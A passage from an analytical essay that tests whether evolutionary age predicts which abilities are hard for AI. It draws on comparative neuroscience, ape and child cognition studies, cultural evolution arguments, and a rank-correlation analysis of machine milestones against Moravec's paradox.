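The other two papers show how much birds and mammals had in common to start with. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba and colleagues) found that birds share most of their inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, with mammals and reptiles, but that many of the excitatory neurons, which activate others, have diverged. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker and colleagues)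 used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each type of cell. Among the excitatory neurons, those in the bird mesopallium most resembled neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

The mesopallium is one of the regions where crows have twice as many neurons as ostriches. If the resemblance comes from a common ancestor, crows and primates may have become intelligent partly by multiplying the same inherited type of cell. Their intelligence would still have evolved separately, but evolving that type of cell could have been the difficult part.

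*Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs*, from March 2026, describes the competing accounts of forebrain evolution as still unresolved. It also notes that cell types can stay much the same while the anatomy around them changes, which would explain why studies of embryos suggest separate origins and studies of genes suggest shared ones.

### Brains before and after the asteroid

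Another possible common cause is the asteroid that killed most dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Biologists can use fossil skulls to estimate an animal's encephalisation quotient (EQ), which is its brain weight divided by its body weight raised to a power of about 2/3 or 3/4, scaled so that the average living mammal scores 1. In charts based on Harry Jerison's work from the 1970s, EQ hardly changes during the age of dinosaurs and rises afterwards. Some writers have concluded that dinosaurs kept every lineage at a low level of intelligence. If so, crows, elephants and people all owe their large brains to the asteroid and are not independent cases.

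Later fossil work supports only part of this. In 2011, Timothy Rowe and colleagues scanned the skulls of some of the earliest relatives of mammals and found that brains had already grown relative to bodies by about 200 million years ago, in stages they linked mainly to smell and touch. Brains also grew in the dinosaurs that led to birds. Ornella Bertrand and colleagues reported in 2022 that the EQ of mammals first fell after the asteroid, because bodies grew faster than brains, and rose only about 10 million years later. But the largest relative brains in both mammals and birds evolved after the extinction, so the asteroid may well have helped.

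An accident of this kind matters much less to an engineer, who does not need an asteroid to make room for a new design, than to someone estimating how many planets have intelligent life. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point about geology and meteor impacts in general. The accident may not apply to octopuses either, but nobody can check because their soft brains rarely leave fossils.

### What the common ancestor could hide

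Extraordinary luck is harder to rule out for nervous systems, because all these animals inherited theirs from an ancestor we share. Some biologists now think that comb jellies, which resemble jellyfish, evolved neurons separately. If they did, it is less likely that neurons required such luck. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the ancestor could also have had some obscure genetic mechanism that made later brains possible without any visible effect at the time. Shulman therefore concludes only that the evidence rules out a hard step much later than the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago.

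There may also have been a hard step between these animals and people. Shulman and Bostrom compare the animals to chess programs, which beat people at chess but use methods that do not extend easily to other tasks. Similarly, a crow might solve problems in a way that further evolution would never turn into human-level thought.

In most mammals, neurons get larger as brains gain more of them, so brain size increases faster than neuron number. Ströckens and colleagues note that songbirds and parrots, like primates, largely avoid this. Their brains could therefore, in principle, add neurons efficiently, but a flying animal cannot carry much extra weight. Most octopuses live for only a year or two and never meet their parents, so they have little time to learn and nobody to teach them. These limits come from how the animals live, and do not show whether the animals' ways of thinking could develop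 further.

Ranking abilities by how often they evolved independently therefore gives almost the reverse of the ranking Brooks drew from the dates, because human-level reasoning then looks like the rare achievement. But an ability can be slow to evolve without needing much luck, and each of these lineages took hundreds of millions of years to get from simple nervous systems to its present abilities. Defenders of the timing premise can argue that this long process was made up of ordinary steps that evolution reliably achieves, but they still need evidence that the final step to human-level reasoning was ordinary too.

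### Why only one species builds radio telescopes

The astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver thinks evolution has no tendency to produce human-like intelligence. In *Paleontological Tests* (2007), he calls the opposite view the Planet of the Apes Hypothesis, after the film in which apes take over the role that humans left vacant.

Lineweaver argues that the apparent trend towards larger brains comes from choosing a feature in which we are extreme. Someone who plotted relative nose length over 200 million years would find a similar rise leading to elephants, but nobody thinks evolution tends towards longer noses. On the brain chart, most lineages stay flat after they separate from ours. The exceptions are dolphins, birds, and the group of hoofed mammals and carnivores, which Lineweaver attributes to shared ancestry. He says that animals with separately evolved eyes have been apart for only about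 500 million of life's 4,000 million years, or 12%, and so inherited most of the same genetic tools. The 12% figure uses years to measure how much evolution happened, the same assumption that weakens the timing premise, but his broader point about inherited tools does not depend on it.

He adds that dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years without building a radio telescope. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) points out that the longest-surviving lineages lack general intelligence and that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction. This suggests that intelligence is often a poor survival strategy, but how long a lineage survives doesn't show how easily an ability evolves.

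Humans are the only technological species so far, but that is weak evidence that such a species would not evolve elsewhere, because human technology is new. In a 2022 exchange of letters with Hanson in Inference, Lineweaver compared people to Asian elephants. Asian elephants evolved only once, so nobody expects to find them on other planets, and he sees no reason to treat a technological species differently. But insects were once the only animals that flew. An observer 300 million years ago could have used the same reasoning to conclude that flight was peculiar to insects, yet it later evolved in pterosaurs, birds and bats.

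Shulman and Bostrom suggest that we are alone because the first technological species prevents others from evolving. The timing makes this plausible. People spread over most of the world in less than 100,000 years. If a second such species would arise, on average, 20 million years after the first, the chance that it would appear before people had done so is about 0.5%.

The reply does not explain why no such species appeared before us. Lineweaver points to continents where our ancestors did not live. Australia, South America and Madagascar were separate from Africa for nearly all of the last 66 million years, and people reached none of them until about 65,000 years ago at the earliest. If typical mammals needed six million years on average to produce human-level intelligence on any one landmass, the chance that all three would fail to produce it in 66 million years would be e^(−3 × 66/6),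 or about 1 in 200 trillion. For that chance to reach even 5%, the average wait must be at least about 66 million years. The calculation treats Madagascar as equal to a continent, but the six-million-year figure would still be implausible if Madagascar counted for less.

These failures, like Lenski's eleven unsuccessful flasks, are left out when we look only at the lineage that succeeded. They show that six million years is a poor estimate of how long evolution takes to get from a typical mammal to a person. A defender of that estimate can answer that the count should start with apes, which never lived on those continents, but must then explain what apes had that other mammals lacked. The failures do not show that the step was hard in Carter's sense, since an average wait of 100 million years would still be much shorter than the habitable window.

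The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, a leading believer in convergent evolution, argued in 2003 that the evolution of something like humans was inevitable. But in a later talk that Smithsonian Magazine describes, he said that other animals would never understand human reasoning or reach human mental abilities.

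## What changed between apes and humans

If human intelligence evolved through ordinary improvements to ape intelligence, biologists should be able to find some of them. They usually compare humans with chimpanzees, but both lines have been evolving since they split, so a difference between the two species could have arisen in either line.

### Brains, neurons and DNA

Over the last few million years, our ancestors' brains grew from about 400 cubic centimetres, roughly the size of a chimpanzee's, to about 1,350, which is less than two doublings. According to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016), the first makers of stone tools, about 2.5 million years ago, had brains about as large as a gorilla's, and steady growth began about 1.8 million years ago. Brains therefore grew little for well over half of the time since our lineage split from that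 of chimpanzees.

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, compared with an estimated 33 billion in a gorilla's and 28 billion in a chimpanzee's, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* The cortex has 16 billion in humans, 9 billion in gorillas and orangutans, and 6 to 7 billion in chimpanzees. These counts are uncertain. Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the human total could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies that put the average human cortex at 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, the lowest of which is only slightly above the gorilla's 9 billion.

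Tripling the number of neurons between chimpanzees and humans may not have needed many genetic changes. Neurons come from progenitor cells, which first multiply by dividing in two, so each extra round of division doubles the supply. Two extra rounds would quadruple it, which is more than enough. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* describes experiments on small pieces of lab-grown brain tissue, in which one stage of the progenitors' division cycle lasted 17.5 hours in human cells and 12.8 hours in chimpanzee cells. Small changes in when genes switch on and off could have produced such differences.

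The common claim that our DNA is about 99% the same as a chimpanzee's is based only on single-letter differences in stretches that line up. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) sequenced the chromosomes of six ape species almost from end to end, including repetitive regions that earlier studies had left out. They found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome had no simple one-to-one match in another species. This is partly because repetitive DNA is hard to line up, and most of the unmatched DNA probably has nothing to do with intelligence. They also identified several genes, including *SRGAP2C* and *NOTCH2NL*, that only humans have and that biologists associate with the evolution of the frontal cortex.

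Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2025), in *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes*, compared 20 complete ape and human genomes to find the parts of ours that changed fastest after the split. They picked out stretches of 500 letters with at least 29 changes, which gave 1,596 regions covering 0.05% of the genome. Some work as switches for genes in developing brain cells. But the same method found 2,517 fast-changing regions in chimpanzees, which did not become technological. Many of these regions also mutate unusually often, so rapid change alone doesn't show that selection was improving anything.

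The genetic evidence therefore doesn't show how much had to change. Tens of millions of mutations separate the two species, and nobody knows whether twenty or twenty thousand of them matter for intelligence. Even if only a few do, that would not prove the step was easy, just as the small size of the genome doesn't.

### A larger brain of the same kind

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks the human brain is distinctive mainly for its size. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she argued that it has about as many neurons as one would expect in any primate brain that large. Her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) reports that a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another rodent's is about 35 times as large, whereas a primate brain with ten times as many neurons as another primate's is only 10 or 11 times as large. If our ancestors' brains had followed the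 rodent rule, tripling their neurons would have required a brain more than five times the size.

Herculano-Houzel's group found that people and seven other primates all have about 8% of their cortical neurons in the prefrontal cortex, the region most involved in planning and abstract thought. Many scientists had expected ours to be unusually large. None of the seven was an ape, but if our prefrontal cortex were exceptional, it should stand out beside a monkey's as well.

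She argues that other apes did not grow such brains because they could not eat enough to support them. A gorilla spends at least eight hours a day foraging and eating, and she calculates that people would need nine and a half hours if they ate as other primates do. Cooking removed this limit by making food quicker to eat and easier to digest. The dates fit only if cooking includes cutting and mashing food with stone tools, which began about 2.5 million years ago. She dates the evidence that people controlled fire to only about 400,000 years ago, when most of the brain growth was over.

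On this explanation, engineers with animal-level AI could reach human level by making it about 3.4 times as large. If the training data grew in proportion, the computation would rise by roughly the square of that, or about 12 times. The computation available for training has grown 3.6-fold a year, so at that rate engineers would wait just under two years. They could also get more electricity more easily than apes could find more hours to eat. The estimate assumes that the machine's design can grow as efficiently as the primate brain did. A mouse's brain could not have grown that efficiently, and a machine that resembled an animal only in its behavior might not either.

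The weak point is the link between neuron count and intelligence. Pilot whales have more cortical neurons than humans do. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) describes the evidence as ambiguous even among primates. Guppies bred for larger brains did better on tests, but a study of laboratory mice found no benefit from more neurons.

### Sixteen tests for apes and toddlers

If humans simply have more of what apes have, they should be better than apes at every kind of mental task. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tests this idea against the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that young children differ from apes in their skills for learning from and communicating with other people, and that they acquire most other human abilities through those skills. It therefore predicts that children too young for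 school will be much better than apes at social tasks but not at physical ones.

Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees averaged 10 years old and the orangutans 6. Each individual took three to five hours to complete the tasks, spread over several days. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

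| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember where food is | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Track food moved out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Track food on a turning tray | 55 | 56 | 46 |
| Track food when cups swap places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Choose the larger amount | 71 | 66 | 64 |
| Choose the larger amount after an addition | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Find food by the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
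| Find food by the bump it makes | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| Reach food with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Choose the tool that will work | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| **Physical average** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Solve a problem after a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Find food by following a person's cues | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Point to a cup to get food | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Gesture where a person can see it | 59 | 34 | 26 |
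| Follow a person's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Work out what a person was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |
| **Social average** | **74** | **36** | **33** |

Children and chimpanzees had the same average score on the physical tasks, but children scored about twice as high as either ape species on the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that two-year-olds understand the physical world about as well as our common ancestor with chimpanzees did, but already have much better social skills.

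Two tasks have a large effect on the averages. The demonstration task had only three trials but makes up a third of the social average. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees on the social tasks falls from 38 points to 20. Reaching food with a stick was a single trial, on which chimpanzees did three times as well as the children. Without it, the children lead by about five points on the physical tasks instead of tying. The children's lead is still larger on the social tasks than on the physical ones, but the difference is smaller than in the headline result.

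The orangutans are also a problem for the idea that ability depends on the number of neurons. They have more cortical neurons than chimpanzees but did worse on the physical tasks, even after Herrmann and colleagues adjusted for the difference in age.

### Was it a fair comparison?

In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) say the study could not separate the effects of species from those of upbringing. The children had spent their lives among people who point at, show and name things for them. Most captive apes have had far less of this. Only the apes were tested in cages, and the groups did not overlap in age. In an earlier study of pointing, apes did worse than children on average, but Leavens found that the two apes raised among people did about as well as the children.

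Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated some of these objections. The apes knew people well, and in a separate test they approached unfamiliar people and objects more boldly than the children did, so shyness is unlikely to explain their low scores. Herrmann and colleagues also pointed out that pet dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. That fits the idea that social skills evolved, since people have bred dogs to live with humans. But most dogs also grow up in human homes, so they may learn some of these skills there.

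The tasks may also fail to detect differences between species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 13 macaques and 5 baboons, whose line split from the apes' between 24 and 29 million years ago. The monkeys did about as well as the apes. Chimpanzees beat the macaques on spatial tasks and tool use, but not on any of the social tasks. Taken at face value, this means that social intelligence changed little in the roughly 20 million years before our split from chimpanzees, and a great deal in the six million since. But Schmitt and colleagues caution that the tasks were designed around human skills, so they may miss what monkeys and apes do well. The sample was also small.

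Later work has strengthened the case that ape tests are reliable. In *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023) tested 43 apes on five tasks every two weeks for a year and a half. Four of the five tasks measured individuals reliably, and lasting differences between the apes explained far more of their results than passing moods or distractions did. The tests can therefore measure real differences between apes, but this doesn't show that comparing apes with children is fair. Other research has narrowed the apparent gap in abilities. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* reports that chimpanzees look in anticipation towards the place where a person falsely believes an object to be, which suggests that they have at least some grasp of other minds.

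The social difference might also have a simple cause. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses Kliesch's proposal that it begins with human babies' slow physical development. A young chimpanzee can soon explore on its own, while a human baby is alert but can't move around, so it spends months watching its caregivers. If Kliesch is right, evolution may have changed what infants pay attention to more than how well they think.

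### Knowledge that accumulates

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Tomasello, a co-author of Herrmann's, think the main human advantage is cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that each generation inherits and adds to. On this view, individual people are only somewhat cleverer than other apes. One of Henrich's examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The explorers tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate, but apparently did not prepare it safely. Burke and Wills died in a place where the Yandruwandha lived well. John King, the only other man still with them, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

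A simple model shows how a small difference in learning could have very large effects. Suppose each generation discovers one new technique and passes on a fraction *r* of everything it knows. The total then levels off at 1/(1 − *r*) techniques. With the same rate of discovery, a species that passes on half of what it knows never has more than 2 techniques, one that passes on 90% reaches 10, and one that passes on 99% reaches 100. The difference between a chimpanzee's tools and ours could therefore make the difference between our brains look much larger than it is.

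Culture also adds search effort that evolutionary time leaves out. If 70 billion people have each lived for 30 years, with brains performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, they have performed about 7 × 10³⁴ operations in total, around three times the earlier estimate for all our ancestors since the split from chimpanzees. Only a tiny part of this thinking produced new knowledge, but most of the organisms in any count of evolution's search effort also contributed little to the result.

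If cumulative culture fully explains the difference between apes and humans, engineers have an enormous advantage, because people have written down so much of their culture. An animal-level machine would need only the ability to learn from it. That ability may be the difficult part, however, since growing up with people does not give an ape the full range of human abilities. The best case is Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up at a research centre surrounded by people using language. In 1993 Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues reported that he carried out 72% of 660 spoken requests correctly, slightly more than a two-year-old girl. The girl went on to learn everything that people learn, while Kanzi never got much beyond combining a few symbols. Something in human biology lets us keep learning from others long after an ape has stopped, and cumulative culture alone does not explain what it is or how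 hard it would be to build.

The benefits of an ability don't fully explain why our ancestors evolved it and the ancestors of chimpanzees did not. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* makes this objection to Tomasello's account of cooperation. Natural selection cannot look ahead, so the benefits of culture today don't explain how its first stages arose. Some theorists propose a feedback loop, in which a little useful knowledge made better learners more successful, and better learners then accumulated more knowledge. Such a loop could run quickly once started, but might take a very long time to start.

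### A new way of thinking

Other researchers believe humans gained an ability no other animal has. In 2008 the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli proposed that only humans can reason about relations between relations. Many animals can learn that two shapes match. Seeing that a pair of identical circles goes with a pair of identical squares is harder, because the pairs share only the relation of sameness. Making analogies, forming scientific theories and understanding hidden causes depend on seeing similarities of this kind.

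Some animals have since done better on these tests than one might expect from the proposal. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two hooded crows that had learned to match single items by colour, shape and number could then match pairs by their relations without specific training. Penn and his co-authors had already argued that animals can pass such tests by noticing how varied a display looks, without reasoning about relations. The dispute is hard to settle because a test simple enough for a crow can often be passed without such reasoning.

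The results from apes and toddlers also give the proposal some support. Children did clearly better than chimpanzees at finding food by the noise it made or the bump it formed under a cloth. Both are physical tasks in which they had to infer something they could not see. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledged that the distinctively human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. They thought it more likely that the ability first evolved for understanding people and later extended to objects.

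The linguists Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky think the new ability was an operation they call Merge, which joins two units into one and can then be applied to its own results. It can join "red" and "ball" into "red ball", then add "the" to make "the red ball", and so on without limit. In *Why Only Us* (2016) they suggested that Merge came from a slight rewiring of the brain, probably within the last 200,000 years. Many linguists and biologists think instead that language developed gradually, through ordinary natural selection acting on communication.

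This type of explanation leaves the size of the engineering gap most uncertain. An operation like Merge takes only a few lines of code, and programmers have used recursive procedures since the 1950s. Engineers could quickly add it to an animal-level machine that lacked nothing else. But it would be useful only if it could operate on everything the machine knew, and nobody knows how much work that would take. The change could also have been extremely unlikely, because the dates are consistent with one hard step since the split.

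The three explanations can all be true. A larger brain could have helped people learn from each other, and language surely helped them pass on what they knew. Of the three, a larger brain of the same kind most clearly supports the claim that the gap is small, but it fits worst with children's uneven results.

### Did selection change?

All three explanations assume that evolution was in some sense working towards human abilities before the split. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputes this, arguing that selection did little to favour technological ability until recently. The ancestors of apes needed to find food, avoid predators and manage life in a group, and they gained little from skills such as making complex tools or sharing detailed knowledge. Once those skills became useful, selection could quickly adapt brains that had evolved for other purposes. Human abilities seem to rise suddenly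 at the end of a chart covering 600 million years, but the rise might look gradual on a chart that starts when selection began to favour them. In the citrate experiments, bacteria evolved the ability to use citrate far sooner when it was their main food, which shows how strong such an effect can be.

Christiano's point supports one half of the argument from evolutionary time and weakens the other. If selection for technology began only two or three million years ago, the step from ape to human happened quickly once selection favoured it, which suggests that it was fairly easy. But the hundreds of millions of years before that no longer show that perception and movement were harder, because selection was not acting on both kinds of ability under the same conditions. Christiano expects AI systems to improve steadily rather than leap ahead as humans did, because developers try to make them useful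 at every stage.

Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. He thinks selection favoured better thinking throughout, since it helps with almost anything an animal does, and that the returns rose steeply near the end. A brain three or four times as large, with some design improvements, was enough to take a species from using sticks to building spacecraft. He also argues that selection would not have kept enlarging an organ that uses so much energy for so long if each addition had helped much less than the last. He therefore expects that a modest improvement to an AI system could produce a similarly large jump in its abilities.

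The growth of the brain is consistent with both explanations. It suggests that the benefits of larger brains kept outweighing their drawbacks, but the reason could be that the brains were getting better at thinking or that there was more and more worth learning. The timing of technology is more informative. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and nearly all of its inventions date from the last 10,000 years. Our brains did not grow in that time, so better brains don't explain the progress from farming to spacecraft. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that chimpanzees would not have reached the moon in another 300,000 years, so the earlier changes in the brain must have made the later progress possible. Even so, the progress from sticks to spacecraft was mostly cultural.

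### The bottleneck that culture removed

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, uses this to argue that human evolution is not evidence that AI will make sudden jumps. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of what it learns is lost when it dies. It passes on only its genes, which change very slowly across generations. Culture let people keep part of what each generation had learned. Pope estimates that a brain adjusts itself about twice a second, or 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one adjustment in that time. If people passed on only a ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture would still have advanced about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. This figure is rough because the calculation treats every adjustment as equally valuable, but the conclusion would hold even if the figure were a thousand times too high.

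In Pope's view, the human jump happened because evolution had been wasting almost all of what brains learned. AI developers waste far less, because they put most of their computation into training a few large models that learn directly from what people have recorded. They don't train billions of systems for a lifetime each, delete them all and then make one small change to the design. A new kind of AI therefore couldn't gain much by keeping learning that is now discarded. Pope does think that AI could advance very fast for other reasons, such as AI systems doing AI research or finding their own training data, but human evolution is not evidence for either.

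AI has a smaller version of the same bottleneck. A language model can work out a great deal during a task, but it keeps none of it afterwards unless developers save the results and train on them. A system that retained everything it learned might improve faster than today's models. But developers already reuse some of this material, and they build each new model on the published research and code behind earlier ones, so the gain would probably be much smaller than the one culture brought to apes.

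Pope's argument also applies to the gap between animal-level and human-level AI. Evolution had to produce an animal that could learn from others before there was any culture to learn from, and the culture then took hundreds of thousands of years to build up. Engineers can give a machine the accumulated culture at the start, even if it cannot do what an animal does.

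## Did machines acquire the newest abilities first?

If the timing and transfer premises are both right, machines should have matched people first at the newest human abilities and last at the oldest. We can compare this prediction with the order of achievements in about 70 years of AI engineering. According to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the pattern that Moravec saw in 1988 still holds. AI systems pass medical licensing exams and write software, but the most capable robot in a typical home is a vacuum cleaner that often gets stuck and needs help, and no robot can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. Because it is easy to find a few examples that fit a pattern, a longer list compiled by a fixed rule is a fairer test.

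### Twelve abilities in order

The table lists abilities that writers on Moravec's paradox often cite as examples. It includes only tasks that both people and machines can attempt. The third column gives the year a machine first matched the people described in the last column.

| Ability | Evolutionary age (years) | Machines matched people | Human standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100,000 | 1950s | Anyone |
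| Chess | 100,000 | 1997 | World champion |
| Recognising faces | 28 million | 2014 | Ordinary people |
| Recognising objects | 500 million | 2015 | One trained person |
| Go | 100,000 | 2016 | A leading professional |
| Transcribing speech | 200,000 | 2016 | Professional transcribers |
| Driving | 500 million | 2023 | Ordinary drivers |
| Programming | 100,000 | 2025 | Best student teams |
| Conversation | 200,000 | 2025 | Ordinary people |
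| Research mathematics | 100,000 | 2026 | Leading mathematicians |
| Walking | 350 million | 2026 | Ordinary people |
| Handling unfamiliar objects | 60 million | Not yet | Ordinary people |

The ages are rough. Skills such as chess did not evolve separately, so all five reasoning skills share Moravec's figure for abstract thought. Driving has the age of steering by sight. The age used for language, about 200,000 years, is disputed. The age for recognising faces is the time since our ancestors split from those of African and Asian monkeys, which also recognise faces. The age for handling objects is roughly that of the first primates with grasping hands. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) uses similar figures, with hundreds of millions of years for vision and hundreds of thousands for abilities specific to humans.

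The dates come from contests and published tests. Erdil dates arithmetic to the 1950s. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) dates Go to AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol in 2016. In 2014 Chaochao Lu and Xiaoou Tang reported a program that was 98.5% accurate at judging whether two photographs showed the same person, compared with 97.5% for people. A year later Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.9% at naming objects in photographs, below a trained person's 5.1%. In 2016 another Microsoft team's system matched professional transcribers of telephone calls, although IBM researchers soon argued that good transcribers make fewer errors than Microsoft had assumed.

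The date for driving comes from a Waymo study of 7.1 million miles driven without a human driver, in only a few cities, which found 85% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. In 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where the best student team solved 11. In the same year Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people who chatted by text with a person and a language model usually picked the model as the human. The date for research mathematics comes from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which announced the solution to a famous problem about fluids.

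The date when machines acquired walking is the least certain, because no standard contest compares robots with people. By October 2026 humanoid robots could sprint and box, according to The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026).

We can rank the abilities from newest to oldest and from earliest machine date to latest, giving tied abilities their average rank. The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For these 12 abilities it is 0.22. Two unrelated orders of 12 things would give a correlation at least that far from zero about half the time. Moving the date for walking to 2020 lowers the correlation to 0.13, and counting walking as still unmatched raises it to 0.25.

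Arithmetic and chess fit the prediction well. Research mathematics and object recognition fit it worst. Research mathematics is among the newest abilities, but machines did not match it until 2026. Object recognition is among the oldest, yet it was the fourth ability that machines matched.

### How much depends on the list

| Change to the list or dates | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.22 |
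| Date reasoning skills and driving from their invention | 0.11 |
| Use ordinary players and programmers as the standard | 0.40 |
| Leave out faces and objects | 0.44 |
| Add three old abilities that are trivial for machines | −0.39 |
| Add three recent abilities that are still hard | 0.06 |
| Add all six | −0.39 |

The argument is stronger when machines are compared with ordinary competitors rather than champions. The original list compares them with champions at chess and Go but with ordinary people at walking. A program called Mac Hack beat a rated amateur at chess in 1967, Go programs could beat typical club players by about 2010, and DeepMind's AlphaCode matched the average entrant in programming contests in 2022. With these dates, the correlation nearly doubles. A supporter of Moravec could still defend the original list's uneven standard, because Moravec considered ordinary people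 champions at seeing and moving.

The three old abilities are sensing temperature, sensing light and keeping a steady heading. All three are older than image-forming eyes, and even bacteria can sense temperature. Machines could do all three before anyone built an electronic computer, with electric thermostats in the 1880s, autopilots by 1914 and photoelectric light meters in the 1930s. Adding these abilities reverses the result, and machines then appear to have acquired the oldest abilities first.

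A defender could reply that a thermostat is too simple to count, and that the list should include only abilities that need a brain. That restriction is reasonable, since some old abilities are clearly simple, but it has to rest on something other than how easily engineers built the machine. If old abilities are left out because they turned out to be easy to build, the ones that remain will always look hard.

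The three recent abilities are cooking a simple meal, assembling furniture with tools, and threading laces, which can be no older than cord. They are at most a few million years old, and robots cannot yet do any of them as well as people. A defender of the link between evolutionary time and difficulty might say they are hard because they rely on much older skills of the eye and hand. By that reasoning, driving is also old, and so is programming, because it relies on ancient memory, so almost any ability can count as old or new.

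### Narayanan's objection

This dependence on the list is the main complaint in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan published in January 2026. He argues that nobody has tested the paradox and that it describes which tasks AI researchers find interesting.

Narayanan sorts tasks by whether they are easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. Thousands of tasks are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is or playing noughts and crosses. Programmers solve them every day, and nobody writes about them. Researchers mostly avoid tasks that are hard for both because they make no progress on them. The tasks that attract attention are easy for people and hard for AI, such as football, or the reverse, such as searching the web.

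For example, suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 in each of the four groups. The correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI is then 0. If we ignore the 50 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task is hard for one and easy for the other, and the correlation becomes −1.

Examples can also drop out of the list as machines improve. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that people used to cite computer vision as a typical case of the paradox, and stopped after deep learning made object recognition much better around 2012. Leaving faces and objects out of the table in the same way doubles the correlation from 0.22 to 0.44.

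Schaal's study comes closer to using an unselected list, because its roughly 19,000 tasks come from O*NET, a US government database of what workers do that wasn't compiled to illustrate a point about AI. He had language models score each task on four features, including how much people's performance varies and how much training data exists. Management, science and engineering came out as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least. Moravec's paradox would suggest the same order, but the scores are predictions based partly on Erdil's account of the paradox. They had a correlation of 0.72 with an earlier index, but that index also relied on ratings of tasks rather than records of what machines have done.

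### Mathematics and the tasks that are hard for both

Narayanan gives examples of tasks that are hard for both people and AI: predicting hit songs and stock prices, deciphering ancient scripts, building a Dyson sphere (a shell of solar collectors around a star) and solving NP-complete problems. Most are poor tests of the argument from evolutionary time because they are hard for reasons unrelated to intelligence or evolution. A stock price already reflects what investors can predict, some scripts survive in only a few short inscriptions, and a Dyson sphere would need an enormous amount of material.

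NP-complete problems are a better test. A typical one is 3-SAT, where the task is to decide whether any set of *n* yes-or-no choices meets every condition on a list, with each condition involving three of the choices. Trying every set takes 2^*n* steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that, for every method, the exponent must grow in proportion to *n* in the worst case. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it by finding methods whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

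Narayanan had written that there are strong mathematical reasons to think NP-complete problems will always be hard for AI. The new methods remove one of those reasons but do not make the problems easy. If the exponent were *n*/log₂ *n*, for example, a problem with 1,000 choices would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and 2¹⁰⁰ is still about 10³⁰. No one knows whether every NP-complete problem can be solved quickly. If there is a limit, it applies to the hardest cases and to every possible method, including any that people use, so it is not specific to AI.

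The results in mathematics are harder to reconcile with his essay, which calls superhuman AI reasoning a myth and describes scientific research as an unsolved, open-ended domain. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof settled a question that had been open for roughly 90 years by showing that the equations for fluid motion can break down in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the result the day OpenAI announced it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, followed in November, also with AI's help. The best mathematicians had tried both problems for generations, so AI reasoning in mathematics is now superhuman at least some of the time.

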